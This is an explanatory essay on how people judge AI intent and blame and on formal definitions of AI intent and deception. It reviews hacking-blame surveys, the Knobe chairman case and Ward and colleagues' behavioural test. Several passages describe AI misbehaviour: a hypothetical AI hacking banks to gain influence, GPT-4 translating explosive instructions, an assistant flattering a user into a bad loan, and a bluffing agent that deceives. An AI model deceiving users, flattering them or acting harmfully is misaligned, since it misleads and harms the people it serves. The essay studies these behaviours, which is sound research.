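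People who say that a robot knows something can also mean it literally without thinking that the robot feels anything. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans each rate half of a list of 14 AI systems and 12 other things. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems' average ratings for planning and self-control ranged from 22 for a robot puppy to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the game Diplomacy. For pleasure and pain, no AI system averaged more than 17, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. An adult human scored above 90 on both measures.

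People don't always treat machines in a way that fits what they say about them. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, review a study in which participants wanted to punish AI systems but mostly would not grant them assets or independence, which the researchers regarded as preconditions for punishment. In another study, people gave up some of their own money to reduce the payout of a computer program that had cheated them, and later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. People may make attributions like these sincerely and still reject them on reflection.

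### Who is to blame for the hacked accounts?

Unlike Jarvis, AI systems usually act for someone. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five studies of how people divide responsibility between an AI system and the person it acts for. In the first, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80.4 against 42.2 out of 100), more blameworthy (78.4 against 45) and better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1).

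The second study varied who chose the goal and who chose the hacking.

| Who made the choices | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants assigned most of the responsibility to whoever chose to hack. It made no detectable difference whether the AI also chose its own goal, which in the last version was to gain influence over society. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause, even though the AI carried it out. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with an earlier study of two humans, in which people generally saw the one who carried out the act as the cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI is less free to refuse than a human.

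In the third study, the human and the AI swapped roles, so the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Together, the second and third studies show how much blame the human and the AI each received in the same role.

| Role | Blame for a human | Blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out the order | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

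The human receives 20 to 40 points more in every role. The two studies recruited participants separately, and those in the third were about seven years older on average, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps. So the first study's result doesn't mean people blame AI systems more than humans. The AI in that study made a worse choice than the user, and a human who made the same choice would have received even more blame.

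The fourth study added the AI's developer, who had either ignored a test showing that the system could attack banks or never run it. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer hardly changed their ratings of the AI but lowered their ratings of the user, most clearly when the user had asked only for money. This is surprising, because the user in that version had also left the system unsupervised.

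In the fifth study, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing differently. The tool received more blame than the language model (79 against 70), even though the language model had devised the plan, so closeness to the harm seems to matter as well as who chose the means.

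Carro and Lagnado argue that intention explains much of the overall pattern, but they didn't ask participants what the user or the AI intended. In the first study, 26% of participants' written explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability and 20% mentioned autonomy. These explanations make their interpretation plausible, but asking participants directly about intent would test it better.

### Where the blame goes when the AI can't take it

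An AI system is not a legal person, so a court can't hold it liable. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reported what happens when people who blame an AI learn this. The 199 American participants acted as jurors in two of four cases of accidental harm, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. After some training in the legal tests for fault, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI.

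Only 36% of participants assigned the AI any fault in at least one of their two cases. The share of verdicts that blamed it ranged from about 10% in a case about a weight-loss plan to 40% in one about a leaked manuscript. These figures are hard to compare with the higher ones from the hacking studies, where the AI chose to commit a crime and participants could give everyone a high score because the ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

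The jurors then learned that the AI could not bear fault, and divided the fault again. Three of them had each given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. The table shows two ways to redistribute the AI's share, each used by one of these jurors, and the third juror's answer.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
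| All the shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The third juror's answer | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Fault moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%) when measured against the first row's method, and in 26 of 95 (27%) when measured against the second. The higher figure counts as a shift only if the company should take on all the fault assigned to the AI, which is a moral and legal judgment. The lower figure doesn't depend on that judgment, but some of it may be ordinary inconsistency, because no group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. A real shift can cost victims money, because American courts usually reduce their compensation in proportion to their share of the fault.

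Jurors who attributed more of a mind to AI were hardly more likely to blame it. The fault they assigned to the AI had a correlation of only 0.12 with how much they thought AI systems can plan and control themselves, and 0.11 with how much they thought such systems feel pleasure and pain. However, the jurors rated the minds of the AI systems they use every day, not the ones in the stories.

### The side-effect asymmetry with robots

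Only one published experiment appears to have tested directly for the side-effect asymmetry with robots, and none seems to have tested for it with software that has no body. In *You Did That on Purpose!*, Kegel and Ghanem (2024) compared a human, a humanoid robot (human-shaped but plainly a machine) and an android (which resembles a real person). They found the asymmetry for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot, and concluded that it becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like.

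Michael and Szigeti found the asymmetry for a company in *The Group Knobe Effect*, so a human appearance can't be necessary in general. People's expectations of the agent may matter more. Quillien and German's causal account predicts a weaker asymmetry when people expect the agent to be indifferent, as they may with an obvious machine. They might expect more concern from companies and human-looking androids.

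The explanations Kegel and Ghanem tested did not account for the asymmetry they found for the android, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Researchers could test it by giving people versions of the chairman story with a person, a company or an AI agent in charge, and asking how much the one in charge ought to care about the environment. Stuart and Kneer's story can't be used to test it because it has no version in which the side effect is helpful.

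### Which judgments carry over

The effect of foresight on moral judgment carries over best from people to AI systems. People judge a robot, like a person or a company, more harshly if it knew what would happen, provided they think the robot can understand the harm. They also blame both humans and AI systems more for choosing harmful means.

How much people blame an AI compared with a human depends heavily on the scenario. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the human more in every role, but Stuart and Kneer cite trolley experiments in which people blamed robots more than humans for *not* sacrificing one person to save several. In one of those experiments, people blamed a human-looking robot about as much as a human, and blamed more mechanical-looking robots more. Results for driving are also mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed the automated driver less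 than the human when both had made mistakes, and another in which people generally blamed automated drivers more.

Ratings also vary between AI systems. Ladak and colleagues asked people how wrong it would be for each system to harm someone and how responsible the system would be for a bad outcome. Average ratings ranged from 23 for a robot vacuum cleaner to 55 for a self-driving Tesla, about the same as for a chimpanzee. Cicero was rated well below the Tesla, although it had the highest score for planning and self-control. A finding about "AI" from an experiment with one robot may therefore not apply to a chatbot, and people may see today's more capable agents differently from any system in the study.

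People's assumptions about motives may carry over least from humans to AI systems. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people viewed an AI that enforces existing moral rules more favourably than a human in the same job, because they suspected it less of ulterior motives. In an inverse-planning model, this means a lower prior for bad intentions. In the earlier example, the probability that Sam was mowing to wake his neighbours rose from a prior of 0.1 to 0.47 after he mowed at seven. If the neighbours' prior for his robot were 0.001 and everything else stayed the same, it would rise only to 0.008. The neighbours could therefore reason in the same way about the same behaviour, yet infer revenge in Sam's case and a badly chosen setting in the robot's.

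## Where do formal definitions of AI intent disagree with human judgments?

Surveys measure what people think of an AI agent, whereas researchers write formal definitions of intent to identify the purpose of the agent's actions. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, proposes the most developed definition of the intention with which an AI agent acts, and applies it to game-playing programs and language models.

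### Guaranteeing the outcome

Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action at least as good as the chosen one. This definition adds the outcome to an alternative, whereas the 2015 rule removes an outcome from the chosen action.

Suppose the robot's designers give it 5 points for a tidy lawn and deduct 1 for using the battery. Mowing is then worth 4 points and staying in the dock is worth 0. If the lawn were going to be tidy anyway, the robot would score more by staying in the dock (5 points) than by mowing (4), so it intends to tidy the lawn. It doesn't intend to wake the neighbours, because mowing would still score more than staying in the dock if they were going to wake anyway.

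The full definition uses a structural causal influence model. This is an influence diagram in which all the randomness comes from background variables, such as the weather or the roll of a die. A "setting" gives each background variable a value. Once we know the setting and the agent's policy, equations determine everything else, so we can ask how another policy would have turned out with the same luck. An agent with policy π intentionally causes a set of outcomes only if they belong to a set Y for which

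EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it in the settings W)

Here EU is expected utility and π̂ is an alternative policy. Y and W must both be minimal, meaning the condition fails if we remove anything from either.

Minimality matters when an agent has several reasons for acting. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and who also ends up on a mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs her 3, so donating is worth 3 overall. Keeping the money would be worth 2 if one benefit came anyway and 4 if two did. Two benefits are therefore enough to make keeping the money better, and one isn't, so each pair is a minimal set. Alice intends all three benefits because each belongs to a minimal set. She doesn't intend to join the mailing list, because any set that includes it works just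 as well without it.

This solves the problem of Hank's five survivors, because each survivor belongs to a minimal set and so counts as intended. But the definition still counts his pleasure in watching the trolley take the bend as intended, because that pleasure forms a minimal set with any four survivors.

### What changed from the 2018 definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had proposed a similar test in 2018 for whether an agent intends to affect something, such as whether a patient lives. They also held that an agent intends a particular outcome only if it is the best outcome the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a video app that is rewarded while its user watches. The app keeps users watching by showing addictive clips, but it gets the most reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about. The 2018 definition implies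 that the app intends the viewing it gets from sleeping users but not the viewing its clips produce. Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition reverses this, because it counts an outcome as intentionally caused only if the agent's decision causes it in the agent's own model of the world.

Both definitions require someone to choose which alternatives to compare an action with. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. People's judgments of intentional action may also depend on which alternatives they imagine, but someone applying a formal definition can choose different ones.

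### Inferring intent from behaviour

The definition depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to find in a real AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. The same minimality conditions apply. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent would choose the best policy after any change to its environment and chooses another policy over the alternative only when that gives strictly higher utility.

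Ward and colleagues apply this version to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. With the coin directly in front of it, this agent still ran to the end, so collecting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent had trained with coins in many places, and it stopped heading for the end once it had the coin. By the behavioural test, only the second agent intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues did not check every minimal set because they consider that impractical.

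The behavioural version also applies to very simple systems. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold and leaves it off when the room is warm, so it passes the test for intending warmth, but most people would probably hesitate to say that it intends anything. Compagno also uses a thermostat to show that a model of goals can fit a system we could explain by causes alone.

### The chairman, step by step

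To apply the 2024 definition to Knobe's chairman, suppose he values the profit at 10, the effort of starting the programme at −1 and the environment at 0. Starting the programme is then worth 9 to him, and rejecting it is worth 0.

If the environmental effect is guaranteed even when he rejects the programme, rejecting it is still worth 0, so the effect gives him no reason to start it. If the profit is guaranteed instead, rejecting the programme is worth 10, which is better than starting it, so he intends to make the profit. Guaranteeing both also makes rejection worth 10, but guaranteeing the profit is enough by itself, so the set containing both isn't minimal. He therefore intends neither to harm nor to help the environment.

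The next table adds two chairmen, one who is delighted by the help and values it at 4, and one who regrets the harm and values it at −4. These values and verdicts don't come from the 2024 paper.

| | Indifferent, harm or help | Delighted, help | Regretful, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of starting the programme | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Value of rejecting it if the environmental effect happens anyway | 0 | 4 | −4 |
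| Value of rejecting it if the profit comes anyway | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of rejecting it if both happen anyway | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| What he intends | Profit | Profit and help | Profit |
| Share who said he affected the environment intentionally | 82% for harm, 23% for help | 56% | More than 80% |

The delighted chairman intends to help because the help alone would have justified the effort of launching the programme. If launching it took an effort of 5 instead of 1, starting it would be worth 9, but he would reject it if the profit were guaranteed whether or not he launched it, so he would no longer intend to help. In general, when the profit alone would justify the effort, he intends the environmental effect only if that effect alone would justify it too.

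This also shows why doubts about the chairman's honesty can't easily explain the gap between the definition and people's answers. Even if he secretly likes damaging the environment, as some readers may suspect, with these numbers the damage would count as intended under the definition only if he valued it at more than 1, enough to launch the programme for its sake.

Legal definitions also differ from people's answers. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton lists twelve requirements, drawn mostly from English and American criminal law. One is that an agent who intends an end also intends the necessary means, and Ward and colleagues designed their 2024 definition to meet it. Another is that a side effect can count as obliquely intended if it is extremely likely. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave this out and define only direct intent.

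Under Ashton's formal rule, a side effect is obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a high threshold, either given the action or given that the agent achieves the intended result. The second condition covers a plane owner whose bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers will almost certainly die if he gets the explosion he wants. The chairman's vice-president tells him plainly what the programme will do, so the environmental effect is obliquely intended under this rule whether it is good or bad.

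| | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 definition | Not intended | Not intended |
| Ashton's oblique intent | Intended | Intended |
| People in Knobe's park study | 82% said "intentionally" | 23% said "intentionally" |

Neither rule can reproduce the side-effect asymmetry, because in both rules whether an effect is good or bad matters only through the agent's own preferences, and the chairman has no preferences about the environment.

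### Other cases

This table compares the 2024 definition's verdicts with human answers in more cases. An asterisk marks a verdict that isn't in the paper but was worked out from the definition.

| Outcome | Does the agent intend it? | What people said | Likely reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent chairman harms the environment | No* | 82% "intentionally"; in a German study, 76% "intentionally" and 32% "his intention" | Mostly the question |
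| Indifferent chairman helps the environment | No* | 23% "intentionally" | Small gap |
| Trolley hits the man on the loop track | Yes* | No data on intention from the loop studies | Unknown |
| The man on the loop track dies | No* | No data on intention from the loop studies | Unknown |
| Expert marksman hits the bull's-eye | Yes* | 79% "intentionally" | Small gap |
| Poor marksman's wild shot hits the bull's-eye | Yes* | 28% "intentionally" | People discount luck |
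| Joe pays an extra dollar for his smoothie | Yes*, if paying is his means | 95% "intentionally" | Small gap |
| Joe gets a commemorative cup | No* | 45% "intentionally" | Possibly the question |
| Arsonist collects the insurance | Yes | No data | Unknown |
| Arsonist's fire destroys someone else's car | No | No data | Unknown |

In the loop case, throwing the switch is worth 3.95 to Hank. If he did nothing and the trolley hit the man on the loop anyway, the five would live and one would die. That outcome is worth 4, more than throwing the switch, so he intends the collision. If the man died anyway without stopping the trolley, doing nothing would be worth −1, less than throwing the switch, so Hank doesn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same verdicts with their definition. As under the 2015 rule, the verdict on the death changes if one variable stands for both the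 collision and the death. They think such a model is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. The loop studies measured permissibility, so they don't show whether ordinary observers separate the collision from the death in this way.

Under the definition, Jake the marksman's skill doesn't affect whether he intends to hit the bull's-eye. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to him and firing costs him 1. If he has a 5% chance of hitting, firing is worth 4. Not firing would be worth 5 if the bull's-eye were guaranteed in just those settings where his shot would have hit it, so he counts as intending to hit it. With a 95% chance, the values are 94 and 95, so he still does. This fits Ashton's view that an intended result must be foreseeable but needn't be likely. If it had to be likely, an assassin who took a long shot and happened to hit could deny having intended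 to kill. But if Jake never considered that his hand might slip and the bullet still hit, his model doesn't include that setting, and the definition doesn't determine whether he intended to hit the bull's-eye that way.

Whether Joe counts as intending to pay the extra dollar depends on how we draw the diagram. Suppose the smoothie is worth 5 to him after the usual price, and 4 after the extra dollar. If the diagram has an arrow from paying the dollar to getting the drink, guaranteeing the payment also guarantees the drink. Leaving the shop would then be worth 4 as well, so he intends the payment as a means. If the diagram instead shows the payment as a separate result of the purchase, guaranteeing it would only cost him a dollar, so he doesn't intend it. The first diagram is more accurate, because the shop won't hand over the drink without the money.

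In Ward and colleagues' arson case, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. They say that he didn't intend to destroy the car, but they didn't survey people about it. His story resembles the chairman's, so many people might say that he destroyed the car intentionally. But only a minority said that about other harmful side effects, such as the sniper revealing his position, so it's risky to predict that a majority would say it about Bob.

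### Disagreeing about intent, or answering another question

The largest gaps in the table come from questions about acting *intentionally*, which is not what the definition is about. Ward and colleagues say that their concept differs from intentional action, but their wording obscures this. Their formal definition states when an agent "intentionally causes" an outcome, and they call the destruction of Alice's car "unintentional". Someone could accept that Bob didn't start the fire in order to destroy the car and still disagree that its destruction was unintentional.

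People's answers come closer to the definition when they are asked about the agent's purpose, as the German students' answers did for the chairman. The 2015 rule was also part of a model that fitted people's answers about what Hank acted "in order to" do. The 2024 rule gives the same result as the 2015 rule for a well-meaning Hank in the side-track case, so this fit indirectly supports the 2024 rule too. Most people also said that David tried to make his coin land on tails, even though few said he made it land that way intentionally when he had no special skill. People would therefore probably agree with the definition about the lucky marksman's aim as well.

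Even for "intentionally", the mismatch over side effects is limited. A majority called the harmful side effect intentional in only two of Lau and Reisenzein's 11 stories. The definition answers "no" for any outcome that gives the agent no reason to act, so it would have matched the majority in the other nine. It wouldn't have predicted how the percentages varied between stories, because it only answers yes or no.

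Some disagreements might remain even if researchers asked only about purpose. About a third of the German students did say the chairman intended harm, and they may have meant it. Few people would agree that Hank threw the switch partly to watch the trolley take the bend, though the definition implies that he did. In another case, Joan pulls a lever that sends an arrow down one of ten paths at random. Under the 2024 definition, she intends the arrow to take path eight whenever it does, because that leads to Bill's death. People rated the arrow's taking that path as much less intentional than the killing. They might still say that she pulled the lever hoping to hit Bill by whichever path led to him, without intending any particular path. They would then be describing her plan more generally than the definition does, and asking only about purpose wouldn't remove that difference.

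### The GPT-4 demonstrations

In 2024, Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They described a situation to it, changed the prompt so that some outcome had already happened or was certain to happen, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed.

In the first demonstration, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided they weren't allergic. Ward and colleagues took the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

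In the second, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana" once. When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. By the test, then, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". In another version, the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana", so by the test it intended "monkey" as a means to "banana".

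The third demonstration went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Because GPT-4 stopped translating once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test implies that it had translated the text to give the user that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive. In that case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make one, just as Louis, who didn't recognise his uncle, didn't intend to run him over. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have given the instructions intentionally.

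Even on the second interpretation, the refusal is poor evidence that GPT-4 wanted the user to know how to make the explosive. The extra sentence guaranteed that the user already knew how to make it, but also named the explosive, and either could have caused the refusal. A control prompt could name the explosive without the guarantee. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the guarantee probably didn't change its behaviour. The ambulance prompt has a milder form of the same problem, because news of an ambulance also changes what advice is appropriate. The banana demonstration is more convincing because the apple version provides a control.

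### Definitions since 2024

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that agents can have intentions even if they learn by trial and error which action to take in each state, without modelling what their actions lead to. They use a definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, by which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition does not explicitly require planning. The 2024 definition in its original form is difficult to apply to such agents because they have no causal model of the world, but the behavioural version can be applied using only their responses.

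Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, uses "intention" narrowly to mean the state of the world that an agent plans towards. The thesis proposes numerical measures of agency and intention for agents that act under uncertainty, and applies them after an agent has caused harm to investigate its behaviour. Because these measures come in degrees, researchers could compare them with people's graded ratings more directly than they could compare a yes-or-no verdict.

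The *Functional Intentionality Test*, proposed by Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, measures how a system behaves overall, not which outcomes it intends. Assessors score the system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then average the five scores. In an invented example, an assistant that drafts and revises contracts scores about 3, the second-highest of five levels, which calls for closer human oversight. An AI chairman that behaved in the same way in both of Knobe's stories would get the same score in both, and the score wouldn't show whether it had acted in order to harm the environment. Chiappetta and Mahari say the test still needs validation.

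*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to a system's design. An outcome counts as intentional if the algorithm is structured the way it is in order to cause that outcome. This can change whose intention is at issue. Suppose a company trains a chatbot only to increase sales, and the chatbot learns by itself to mislead customers. The behavioural test might show that it misleads them as a means to a sale, while a test of the design might find no such purpose.

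Nobody appears to have compared the 2024 definition or any of these newer proposals with people's judgments of the same cases. Ashton and Franklin mention their own then-unpublished experiments, which found only small differences in how people ascribe intent to algorithms. Researchers could make a direct comparison by describing one AI agent's beliefs and rewards in full, then asking separate groups whether it acted in order to cause an outcome, whether it intended that outcome and whether it caused it intentionally. The most useful cases would be those where the definition leads to surprising conclusions, such as Hank's pleasure in the bend and the separation of hitting a man from killing him.

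## Should a definition of AI intent follow human judgments?

Suppose an AI system manages a company and, like Knobe's chairman, starts a polluting programme because it values only profit. Under the 2024 definition, the system did not intend the pollution, but many people would probably say that it polluted intentionally. Researchers could change the definition, keep it because it serves its purpose, or keep several definitions for different purposes.

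*The Reasons that Agents Act* offers the clearest support for the idea that a definition should match common usage. Ward and colleagues write that their definition captures the common-sense concept, but they mean the intention with which an agent acts, so they don't try to match what people call intentional. Few researchers, if any, argue that a definition should reproduce survey answers about the word "intentional".

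Others choose a definition to suit a purpose. Ashton wrote *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* partly to protect programmers from legal action, and based its definitions on legal precedent because definitions from psychology or ethics would be less likely to protect them. Cano Córdoba designed measures of intention for investigating a system after it has caused harm.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, supports keeping several definitions, at least for deception. Shkolnikov argues that a definition without intent can help classify risks but is too coarse to explain why a model gave a misleading answer. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* combines the two approaches, requiring intent for deception but grading research projects by the risk they pose, whatever the researchers intended.

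### The case for matching

Researchers already give people's judgments some authority. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. The patient dies, and their definition implies that the robot did not intend the death. If it had implied the opposite, they would presumably have changed the definition. But they relied on their own intuitions about such examples, not on surveys, so their practice supports matching intuitions about clear cases more than matching majority opinion.

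The word "intent" also has its ordinary meaning in court. In the English murder case R v Moloney, Lord Bridge advised judges not to elaborate on the meaning of intent and to leave it to "the jury's good sense". Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense too. An AI system can't stand trial, but Ashton suggests that evidence of its intent could help a court assess its owner. If an engineer testified that a system did not intend to harm customers, jurors might conclude that it did not foresee the harm, although that doesn't follow from the engineer's definition of intent.

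Legislation could create the same problem. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed defining deception by an AI system as an intentional act that aims to distort a user's understanding or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Whether such a law covered a particular chatbot would depend on how judges understood "intentional".

Customers and journalists will also judge AI systems by their own concept of intent, whatever definition engineers use. A company that responds to a complaint with a technical definition may be right about its system and still not address the complaint.

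### The case against

A judgment about what an agent intends should help predict what it will do. Suppose the AI manager has the indifferent chairman's values of 10 for the profit, −1 for the effort and 0 for the environment. Its values and plan are the same whether the programme harms or helps the environment, so calling only the harm intentional doesn't help predict its behaviour.

The asymmetry also causes trouble when people use intent to decide on blame. A review board might consider how bad an outcome was and then increase the penalty if the system caused it intentionally. If people call the outcome intentional partly because it was bad, the board counts its badness twice.

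There is also no single set of judgments for a definition to match. As the German studies of the chairman story found, answers depend on whether the question uses "intentionally" or "intention", and the size of the asymmetry varies between groups.

Ashton also objects that developers who build their own idea of intent into their systems may end up shaping the law without democratic approval. This objection applies to technical definitions too, unless they come from existing law, as Ashton's do.

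### If the asymmetry is a bias, and if it isn't

How strong these arguments are depends partly on whether people who call only the harm intentional are misapplying the concept or using it competently. If they are misapplying it, researchers should discount intuitions about harmful side effects but can still rely on clear cases such as the surgeon. If they are using it competently, their answers are good evidence of what "intentionally" means, but a definition of what an agent *aims at* needn't match those answers, because aiming at something is a different concept from doing it intentionally.

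Jurors will understand "intent" in their own sense, whether or not that sense is biased, so they may misunderstand an expert who uses the word differently. If people's judgments are biased, experts should explain their definition or avoid the word, but if people are competent, experts should answer the question that people are asking. Knowing about a bias can help a company predict whom the public will blame, but it gives no reason to think that the public is right.

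The objection about prediction is strongest if the asymmetry is a bias, and weaker if Quillien and German are right that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended on the agent's attitude. Suppose an engineer changes how much the AI manager values the environment. A penalty of more than 9 for pollution would stop the harmful programme, but no bonus for helping the environment would stop the helpful one. So only the harm depends on the manager's indifference, which is useful to know when deciding what to retrain. But the engineer can calculate this without asking what people would call intentional.

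Counting badness twice is a mistake if the asymmetry is a bias. It is also a mistake if the concept contains a moral standard, as Knobe and Pettit think, because the review board would then apply that standard again. On the causal account the problem is smaller but remains, because norms still influence which alternatives people imagine.

Whether a definition of AI intent should match a group's judgments also depends on why groups differ. If the differences come from bias, there is no reason to match any group. If they arise because competent speakers apply the norms of their own community, two groups can disagree without either being wrong, and anyone who wants to match their judgments has to decide whose norms count.

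### An assistant that says what pleases

AI assistants' tendency to flatter users and agree with them makes the choice more concrete. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes research in which human raters sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Training on ratings is the usual explanation for this behavior, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that the evidence is mostly observational.

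Suppose Lena asks an assistant whether the sales forecast for her café is sound. The forecast contains an error, but the assistant praises it as sound. Lena believes the assistant, rates the answer highly and borrows money to expand. Suppose also that the assistant was aiming for a high rating, which its training makes plausible but doesn't prove.

Whether Lena's false belief is a means or a side effect depends on why the false answer gets a higher rating. Suppose an honest answer gets 4 out of 10 and the false one gets 9. The extra 5 points may come from her belief that the forecast is sound, from her pleasure at hearing praise, or from both, in which case the belief adds 3 points and the praise adds 2. Under the 2024 definition, the assistant intends an outcome of the false answer if guaranteeing that outcome would have made the honest answer just as good as the false one.

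| | Belief earns the points | Praise earns the points | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Honest answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Honest answer, if she held the false belief anyway | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Honest answer, if she heard the praise anyway | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Honest answer, if both happened anyway | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Her false belief is | A means | A side effect | A means, along with the praise |

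If praise earns the points, the assistant could earn just as many by pointing out the error and praising a part of the plan that deserves it. If her belief earns them, honest praise won't help, so the developer has to change what the training rewards.

### Did the assistant deceive her?

In 2023, Ward and three co-authors proposed a definition of deception that requires intent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) give its three conditions in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. An agent deceives a target about a proposition if the agent intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the agent does not believe it. They define belief by behaviour, so an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

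They illustrate the definition with a bluff. A general's army is strong with probability 0.9, and the enemy attacks only if the general retreats. The general gains 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits the army, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. Always defending is worth 2 + 0.9 = 2.9, while retreating only when weak is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the enemy never attacked, retreating only when weak would be worth 3, and so would be better than always defending. So a general who always defends does it to prevent an attack, and deceives the enemy whenever the army is weak.

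Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents that don't deceive. One method removed the agent's influence on the target from its training. An agent trained this way learned nothing useful in a game where it could gain only by influencing the target's bet. Another method checked each policy against the definition, rejected the deceptive ones, and found the best honest policy. For this purpose, the definition has to separate deceiving from informing, whether or not most people would use the same words.

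The definition requires the agent to intend the target's decision, not the false belief. Lena's assistant intends her high rating in all three columns of the table. If the rating depends on her belief, and the assistant doesn't believe that the forecast is sound, it deceives her. If praise alone earns the points, she would give the same rating whatever she believed, so her rating doesn't reveal a false belief. Her decision to borrow does reveal one, but the assistant doesn't intend that decision. Whether the assistant deceives her then depends on whether the decision it intends must also be the one that reveals her false belief. The two published games can't be used to settle this, because the target makes only one decision in each.

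The condition about the agent's own belief also needs careful wording. An assistant that calls every forecast sound doesn't respond to whether a forecast is sound, so by the behavioural test it doesn't believe that Lena's is, and the condition holds. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* rewords the condition to require that the algorithm would behave differently if the proposition were true. An assistant that praises every forecast would behave the same, so under this wording it doesn't deceive anyone. The same is true of the bluffing general, who defends whether the army is strong or weak.

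Both wordings exclude honest mistakes, such as when an assistant checks the forecast but misses the error. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures how models' conformity varies with their uncertainty, which is a reason to find out what an assistant knew before calling its agreement deceptive.

Nobody appears to have asked ordinary people about a case like Lena's. If they judged it as they judge the chairman, many would say that an assistant that knew about the error misled her intentionally, even if praise alone earned the rating. More might say so if she lost her savings than if the forecast was for a school project, although the definition of deception doesn't take account of how much she lost. If the forecast was sound and the assistant praised it only for the rating, fewer would probably say that it informed her intentionally.

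### Intent in tests for deception

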